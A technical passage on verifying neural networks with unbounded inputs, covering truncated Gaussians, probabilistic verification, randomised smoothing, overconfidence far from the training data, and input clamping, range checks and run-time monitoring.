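The unsafe probability lies between the unsafe probability inside the box and that value plus the probability outside the box. Truncation therefore adds an uncertainty no larger than the probability outside the box. If an analysis proves the whole box safe for 784 inputs, the unsafe probability is at most 1.5×10⁻⁶ for k = 6 and at most 88 per cent for k = 3. However, a larger k also means a larger box, which makes a relaxed analysis looser.

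The first term is the proportion of unsafe inputs among those in the box, multiplied by the probability that an input falls in the box. If 1 per cent of the inputs drawn from the box with k = 3 are unsafe, they contribute 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.0012 to the total. Some programs rescale a truncated Gaussian so that its total probability is 1, and their results need to be multiplied by the box's probability in the same way.

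Heavy-tailed inputs need much wider limits. If P(X > t) = t⁻², leaving out a probability of 10⁻⁶ requires t = 1,000, compared with a one-sided limit of 4.75 for a standard Gaussian. With 784 such heavy-tailed inputs, keeping the bound nq at 10⁻⁶ requires t = 28,000. Taking logarithms of the inputs before they enter the network, as people often do with incomes, reduces these two limits to 6.9 and 10.2 without changing the probability left out.

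A generative model turns random numbers, called latent variables, into an image or other output. These variables often follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which has no bounds, so reachability analysis needs to restrict them to a finite range. With ten independent latent variables, restricting each to [-5, 5] leaves out about six draws in a million. To verify a classifier on generated images, one can treat the generator and classifier as a single network and use this box as its input set. The result applies only to images the generator produces from the box, which may not include every realistic image.

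Gaussian random numbers generated by a computer may have a hard limit. The Box–Muller method computes a Gaussian value as √(−2 ln u) cos(2πv) from two uniform random numbers u and v. If the smallest possible u is 2⁻³², the result cannot exceed 6.66, so a box with k = 6.66 covers every draw. Other algorithms treat the tails separately, so the limit depends on the software.

### Confidence regions

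Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, apply the same accounting to ellipsoids. They call a set a p-level confidence region if it contains the random input with probability at least p. If the network is safe on the whole region, it is safe with probability at least p. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, they use

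(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ χ²ₙ(p),

where χ²ₙ(p) is the value that a sum of n squared standard Gaussians stays below with probability p. For 784 independent standard Gaussians and p = 1 − 10⁻⁶, this is a ball of radius about 31.4.

If they know only the mean and the covariance, they replace the right-hand side with n/(1 − p), which follows from Chebyshev's inequality. Without the Gaussian assumption, the radius rises from 31.4 to 28,000. This equals the limit for 784 heavy-tailed inputs because Chebyshev's inequality also allows tails that shrink as t⁻². The formula doesn't apply to the heavy-tailed example, though, because its variance is infinite.

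To check the region, Fazlyab and colleagues describe each ReLU by y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy, which is the complementarity encoding without the variable q. These constraints need no pre-activation range, although finite limits can tighten the analysis. Relaxing these constraints gives a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that constrains matrices. The ellipsoid represents the input in that program, so the ellipsoid's size still affects the result.

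A single ellipsoid can give a useless answer even when the analysis of the network is exact. Suppose a network has 784 standard Gaussian inputs and outputs the first one, x₁, which is unsafe above 3. The probability of an unsafe output is 0.13 per cent. But a ball around the origin avoids the unsafe region only if its radius is at most 3, and a typical input vector has length 28. The ball contains almost no probability, so the method can guarantee safety only with a probability close to zero.

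A confidence region doesn't have to be an ellipsoid, or even bounded. Suppose the first layer has 100 neurons with weight vectors wᵢ. Each product wᵢ·X is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖wᵢ‖, the Euclidean length of wᵢ, so with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶, all 100 products stay within about ±5.7‖wᵢ‖. The inputs that satisfy these 200 inequalities form an unbounded polyhedron, because at least 684 dimensions remain free, yet every first-layer neuron has a finite range on it. For the same probability, the ball gives ±31.4‖wᵢ‖, and the corresponding box gives ±170‖wᵢ‖ if the neuron's weights all have the same absolute value. The unbounded region is therefore much better than the ball or the box for a relaxed analysis.

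### Adding up safe and unsafe pieces

A verifier can divide the inputs into pieces and add up the probabilities of the unsafe ones, instead of checking whether one region is entirely safe. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a star set whose coefficients α have a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Its probability is the probability that α satisfies the predicate Cα ≤ d. An exact analysis splits the ProbStar as it would any star, and the probabilities of the unsafe parts add up to the probability of a violation.

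The method starts from a truncated Gaussian, but exact splitting doesn't need the truncation. If x is a standard Gaussian, the clamping network outputs 1 exactly when x ≥ 1, an unbounded region with a probability of 15.9 per cent. Using probability avoids the earlier problem that a proportion of an infinite volume has no meaning, because the total probability is always 1. Calculating the Gaussian probability of a polyhedron in many dimensions remains hard.

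Boetius and colleagues avoid that calculation by using boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute for independent inputs. For correlated Gaussians, they put a linear layer in front of the network. Their algorithm, PV, accepts a box with infinite sides. It calculates output bounds for each box, marks the box safe, unsafe or undecided, and then splits the most probable undecided boxes. The safe boxes give a lower bound on the probability of safety, and the unsafe boxes give an upper bound.

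PV cuts an unbounded input at 0, and then cuts the upper half at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a standard Gaussian, the part above 8 has probability 6×10⁻¹⁶. For the heavy-tailed quantity, ten cuts from 2 to 1,024 leave a probability of less than 10⁻⁶ above 1,024. The box from 512 to 1,024 is very wide, but its probability is so small that PV can leave it undecided. PV can also leave an infinite box undecided, since repeated cuts make its probability as small as necessary. PV is therefore complete under mild conditions, even though the bounds it computes for an infinite box may be useless.

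Boetius and colleagues used the FairSquare benchmark, which derives from a data set about people's incomes, to test unbounded inputs. Every input except sex is unbounded. The benchmark has three small networks, two fairness properties and three input distributions, for a total of 18 combinations. One property, demographic parity, compares the probabilities of a favourable decision for the two sexes, and the other makes the same comparison among qualified people only.

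PV solved four more cases than FairSquare, an older verifier, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor and with a 15-minute limit. On the cases both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657. This is good evidence that unbounded inputs are not an obstacle in themselves. But the networks have two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons, so the test doesn't show that the method would work on large ones.

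A uniform distribution still requires a set of finite volume. When Boetius and colleagues measured how often ACAS Xu networks violate property 2 under uniformly distributed inputs, they therefore intersected the property's unbounded input set with the networks' stored input ranges. For network N4,3, they found that between 1.12 and 1.75 per cent of the inputs in this bounded set violate the property.

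Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, truncate the Gaussian once, at the start, to a set that holds, for example, more than 99.999 per cent of the probability. They then sample the network to find where safe and unsafe inputs meet, and use a regression tree to place the cuts near that boundary. Their upper bound is 1 minus the probability of the unsafe boxes, so it counts everything outside the initial set as possibly safe. They claim that the gap between the bounds falls below any chosen ε, but it can't become smaller than the probability outside the initial set.

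That remainder hardly matters in their experiments. On property 2 for nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between their bounds was 0.015 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar. Even the smallest gap is about 1,500 times the 10⁻⁵ that such a truncation leaves out. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, their gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. The undecided boxes cause nearly all of the uncertainty, and their number grows with the number of inputs.

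*BaB-prob* (2025) splits at neurons' pre-activations instead of cutting the inputs into boxes. It adds Gaussian noise to a correctly classified input and checks whether the network keeps its decision with at least a given probability. On small test networks, its results and PV's matched the known answers, while the semidefinite method was incomplete. Splitting at neurons again produces pieces that aren't boxes, and according to the paper, calculating high-dimensional Gaussian probabilities analytically can take a long time.

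### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing requires neither a box of inputs nor an analysis of the network's layers. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class f outputs most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a tight robustness guarantee for g.

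Suppose f assigns the noisy versions of x to class c with probability p > ½. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the centre of the noise. Among all sets of inputs with probability p, the one that loses the most probability is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Its new probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is at most t. This stays above ½ as long as

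‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, g therefore returns c everywhere within 0.64 of x. The argument uses the whole Gaussian, including its tails, so it needs no added term for truncated probability. The ball around x is bounded, but the method derives its radius without assuming that the inputs are bounded. If a program clips noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 255 before classifying them, the clipping is treated as part of f.

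In practice, p is unknown, so a program classifies many noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower confidence bound on p. If all of 100,000 copies receive class c, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that any network can have certified from that many samples at that confidence. The certificate also has a 0.1 per cent chance of being based on an unlucky sample, a risk that sound verification doesn't carry.

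Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 per cent of ImageNet images against changes of Euclidean length below 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Such a change could alter one colour value by 127 grey levels, or every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by about a third of a grey level. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, so it doesn't apply when the base classifier f is deployed without the noise.

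*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) instead adds the noise to a generator's latent vectors and classifies the generator's output. The certified ball then lies in the latent space and covers the changes to an image that its latent vectors produce, again without a box around the latent variables.

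## What a network does outside the assumed range

A proof on a bounded set gives no information about inputs outside it. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for every x in [0, 1], so a verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 0.1 there, but at x = 1,001 the output is 1,000. The ACAS Xu networks that violated property 4 only above the speed limit are a more realistic example.

The proof also covers inputs slightly outside the set if we know how fast the network's output can change. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output has a maximum rate of change L. If all outputs on the set are at least m away from the unsafe region, the network stays safe up to a distance of m/L outside the set. But the easiest way to estimate L is to multiply the norms of all the weight matrices, and in a deep network this estimate is often so large that the guaranteed distance is negligible.

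### Straight lines far from the data

As shown earlier, every ray x₀ + td eventually stays inside one linear piece, where the slope along the ray is f⁰(d), the output at d of the network without its biases. From there on, each output either stays constant or changes at a constant rate.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3 and examined their outputs beyond that range. A ReLU network that leaves the range with a slope of about 6 continues along roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and the error keeps growing. A sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The two levels can differ because each depends on the summed contributions of the hidden neurons still active on that side.

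A single GELU neuron is flat on one side, but the trained GELU network grew on both sides because 34 of its neurons had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. At x = 200 and x = −200, it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with different widths and starting weights, 14 grew on both sides.

A ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation is sometimes correct. According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval containing 0 extrapolates with almost no error, because |x| is piecewise linear and its only corner is inside that interval.

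### Why a classifier becomes certain

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between the logits.

Suppose the gap between the two logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance along some ray. The confidence is 50 per cent where the logits tie, 99.3 per cent ten units further on, where the gap is 5, and 99.995 per cent after twenty units, even if there are no training examples nearby.

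In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that, for almost every input x, a ReLU network's confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU, as well as average and max pooling. On each linear piece of the network, the logits have the form Vx + a, with one row of V per class, and the theorem assumes that no piece has a V with two identical rows.

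The proof uses the last piece of the ray, where the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k and v_k is the k-th row of V. If one class has a larger v_k·x than all the others, its lead over each of them grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. "Almost every" excludes the inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_k·x. These inputs have zero volume because the rows of V differ.

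From any starting point, the confidence along a direction d tends to 1 exactly when the bias-free network's output f⁰(d) has a single largest entry. If all the logits become constant along the ray, every entry of f⁰(d) is 0 and the confidence settles below 1. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would have identical rows in V unless its output is constant.

An input need not be very far outside the assumed range for a classifier to be highly confident about it. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

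Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only shifts the effect to larger inputs. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions still accepts these inputs, because their predictions have high confidence.

### Remedies and their measured effect

Hein and colleagues propose a training method, ACET, that adds noise images to the training data. Near each one, it searches for the image with the highest confidence and penalises that confidence. On CIFAR-10, ACET reduced the mean confidence on noise from 82.5 to 10 per cent, the minimum for ten classes. On noise chosen to maximise confidence, it fell from 100 to 11 per cent. The test error did not rise. But the trained network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies. The median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and didn't change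 on CIFAR-100.

A guarantee for distant inputs requires a different architecture. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) combines the classifier with estimates of how densely the training data cover each region. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use a second network to estimate the probability q that an input belongs to the task at all. If the classifier gives class y probability p, the combined system gives it

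qp + (1 − q)/K,

where K is the number of classes. The second network's last layer has only negative weights. The ReLU values it receives are never negative, so as they grow they can only push q towards 0 and the confidence towards 1/K. The proof requires that at least one of those values keeps growing along the ray, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy was 94.99 per cent, compared with 95.01 for a standard network.

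*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) introduces PreLoad, a method that adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit of that class is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's values, so it grows quadratically while the other logits grow linearly. With a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, a standard network accepted 99 to 100 per cent of random inputs scaled by 10,000, and PreLoad accepted none.

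This guarantee applies only in the limit, and a quadratic term may exceed a linear one only at large t. For example, 0.01t² exceeds 0.5t only once t is above 50. Because of the squares, the logits are also no longer piecewise linear, so the exact methods described earlier can handle the hidden layers but not the extra logit.

Another approach averages the predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that even an approximation that takes little compute prevents arbitrarily high confidence. Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), qualifies this result. With finitely many features, the variance of the output grows only quadratically with distance, so its standard deviation grows linearly,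 as the logit gap does. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit and its standard deviation by 0.25, the averaged confidence tends to Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent. The extension makes the variance grow cubically, so the standard deviation outgrows the gap and the confidence falls towards 50 per cent.

### Later findings

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports results that seem to show the opposite of the theorem. On eight data sets, as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a cautious constant, the best single prediction to make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar images produced smaller values in the later layers, so the biases dominated the output. Adversarial inputs were an exception.

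The difference in inputs can reconcile the two results. Kang and colleagues tested rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, which are strange but not enormous, and their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. The theorem concerns inputs whose size grows without limit. This is a better explanation than the one Rocha and colleagues partly rely on, that softmax outputs can't diverge, which doesn't explain much because a confidence of 100 per cent is also a bounded output.

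Layer normalisation inside the network can also keep its outputs bounded. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, both computed afresh for each input. By the argument given earlier for standardised images, none of the m normalised values in a layer can exceed √(m − 1), which is about 11.3 for 128 neurons. Unless a connection bypasses this step, all later layers have finite ranges on the whole of ℝⁿ, and Rashid and colleagues conclude that such networks avoid arbitrarily high confidence. Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect, because after training it uses a stored mean and variance, which makes it an affine map.

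Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, bound the size of the output in terms of the training data. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks and the average over random starting weights. They also show that weights which fit the training data perfectly can still give arbitrarily large outputs, so the bound depends on which of these weights training produces. In experiments with two layers of 128 neurons, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued in a straight line, while the outputs of those with it levelled off. Levelling off was wrong for one of the targets, which was a straight line.

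Uncertainty estimates remain unreliable far from the data. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested four deep-learning methods and two other statistical methods on synthetic data. All six gave reasonable probabilities on ordinary test data, but none of the deep-learning methods consistently became less certain on inputs far from that data. Grefsrud and colleagues used only three data sets and warn against generalising from them.

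### Clamping the input

An engineer can instead make the bounded-input assumption true. Let B be the box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, and let a program replace each input xᵢ with

min(max(xᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ)

before it reaches the network. Call the result clamp(x). It always lies in B, so if every input in B gives a safe output, the clamped network gives a safe output for every real input. Inputs already in B don't change, so the clamped network's reachable set on ℝⁿ is exactly the original network's reachable set on B. Analysing B therefore causes no false alarms either. Along any ray the clamped network eventually becomes constant, so the confidence theorem no longer applies.

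A proof over B may not extend to clamped inputs from outside B if the property restricts the inputs. Suppose B = [0, 10]² and the property concerns inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂ + 5. The input (20, 12) satisfies this condition, but the clamp turns it into (10, 10), which doesn't, so a proof for the inputs in B that meet the condition doesn't cover it. This can't happen if the property gives each input its own interval and every interval overlaps B's range for that input. Property 4 has this form, so clamping the own speed at the old limit would make the five failing networks satisfy it at every higher speed too.

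A more serious limit arises when the required output depends on the true input. Suppose an analyst has proved that a network never recommends more than 2 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, for weights from 40 to 150 kg. A patient who weighs 200 kg gets the dose for 150 kg, which is at most 300 mg and below the permitted 400 mg. A child who weighs 20 kg gets the dose for 40 kg, which may be 80 mg when only 40 mg is safe. The network can't correct this, because it receives 40 kg as its input whether the patient weighs 20 kg or 40 kg.

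In general, the proof shows that the output is acceptable for clamp(x). It shows the same for x only if every output acceptable for clamp(x) is also acceptable for x. This condition holds for the heavy patient but not for the child.

Clamping doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Hein and colleagues projected their scaled noise images back into the pixel range, which is the same operation as clamping. The standard networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on 98.7 to 99.9 per cent of these images. After training with ACET, this share was at most 3.4 per cent on three of the data sets but 50.2 per cent on the house-number data set.

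### Infinity and NaN

A clamp turns plus infinity into u and minus infinity into l, so the guarantee covers both. For NaN, the result depends on how the programmer wrote the clamp, because every < or > comparison with NaN is false. Code that returns l if x < l, u if x > u and otherwise x will return NaN. Code that keeps x if x > l and otherwise returns l turns NaN into l. If x is NaN, Python's `max(x, l)` returns NaN, but `max(l, x)` returns l. The C function `fmax` returns l in either order.

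NumPy's `clip` and PyTorch's `clamp` normally return NaN for a NaN input. Exporting a model to other software can change this, so the deployed program is worth testing with a NaN.

Neither behaviour is satisfactory. If the clamp returns l, the proof applies, but a broken sensor looks like one reporting its minimum. If the clamp returns NaN, the network's output is usually NaN too. A NaN output passes a safety check that rejects y > 5 but fails one that requires y ≤ 5. The program should test for NaN before clamping.

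### Rejecting and monitoring

A program can reject an out-of-range input instead of changing it, and switch to a fallback such as a human operator or a simpler controller. A run-time monitor, which is a program that observes the network in use, may score how unusual an input looks or check the output.

| Method | What the network receives | What the method guarantees | A legitimate input outside B |
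|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | the nearest point in B | safe outputs for all real inputs, if safety depends only on the output | gets the answer for a different input |
| Range check | x, if it lies in B | everything proved on B, for every accepted input | gets no answer from the network |
| Novelty score | x, if it looks familiar | usually only a measured error rate | may get an answer or a refusal |
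| Output check | any x | the checked property, for every released output | gets an answer if it passes |

A range check would protect the child in the dosing example by preventing the network from giving a dose for any weight below 40 kg. An output check would too, by comparing the dose with the patient's true weight. But both methods need a safe fallback, since a controller in flight can't just stop producing commands. Range checks also work for any polyhedron, since testing Ax ≤ b takes one matrix multiplication, while finding the nearest point of a general polyhedron requires solving an optimisation problem.

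A range check with tight limits can reject many ordinary inputs. If the limits come from 999 training examples with 100 independent features, the check would refuse about 18 per cent of ordinary new inputs, by the earlier calculation. Clamping would let the network answer all of them, after slightly changing one or two features.

The inputs a range check rejects may also be the ones that matter most. If a fever detector's training data stop at 41 °C, the check rejects a patient at 42 °C, who clearly has a fever. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, notes that an extreme example of a class can lie far from the data and still quite certainly belong to that class. It adds that some doubt should remain, since trends don't always continue.

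Novelty scores based on distance from the training data have the same weakness. In a test by Rocha and colleagues, 56.3 per cent of distant queries could be answered from the training data alone with the right kind of rule, but distance-based scores gave those queries the highest uncertainty.

Novelty scores can catch unfamiliar inputs inside the box, which a range check can't, but they are much less reliable there than on distant inputs. With thresholds that reject 5 per cent of familiar images, a standard CIFAR-100 network wrongly accepted 77 per cent of realistic unfamiliar images, and PreLoad accepted 26 per cent. PreLoad's perfect score on distant inputs matters less for images, because almost any image scaled by 10,000 leaves the pixel range, and a range check would reject it without any training.

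An engineer can also combine the methods by clamping the input and recording whether the clamp changed it. The network then always produces an output, and the rest of the system can use this record to detect when the output was computed from a changed input.

### One clamp or two ReLUs

Software that supports only ReLU can still represent a clamp as l + ReLU(x − l) − ReLU(x − u). This is a bad choice for a relaxed analysis because, as with the clamping network, the bounds widen with the input range, and the analysis loses the limit that the clamp provides.

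An analyser that treats the clamp as one operation keeps the constant bounds l and u, as with hard tanh. Every later neuron then has a finite pre-activation range. If the inputs are unrestricted, the relaxed analysis returns the same result as it would starting from B. A mixed-integer solver needs only a variable between l and u for each clamped input, with no binary variable or big M. In the deployed program, a clamp written with comparisons also avoids the rounding error that the two-ReLU version introduces when x is very large.

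Even a single clamping operation adds work to exact analysis, because each clamped input has three linear pieces. Five unrestricted inputs give 3⁵ = 243 combinations of pieces before the first layer, and 784 pixels give about 10³⁷⁴. If the property restricts each input to its own interval and these intervals overlap B, the analyst can avoid this work by leaving out the clamp and starting from the part of B within those intervals.

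If the property relates several inputs, constant bounds lose that relation. Suppose x₁ ≥ x₂ and both inputs are clamped to the same limits, l and u. Clamping preserves their order, but the constant bounds also allow the first clamped value to be l and the second to be u. Adding the inequality between the clamped values to the relaxed set removes these impossible combinations.
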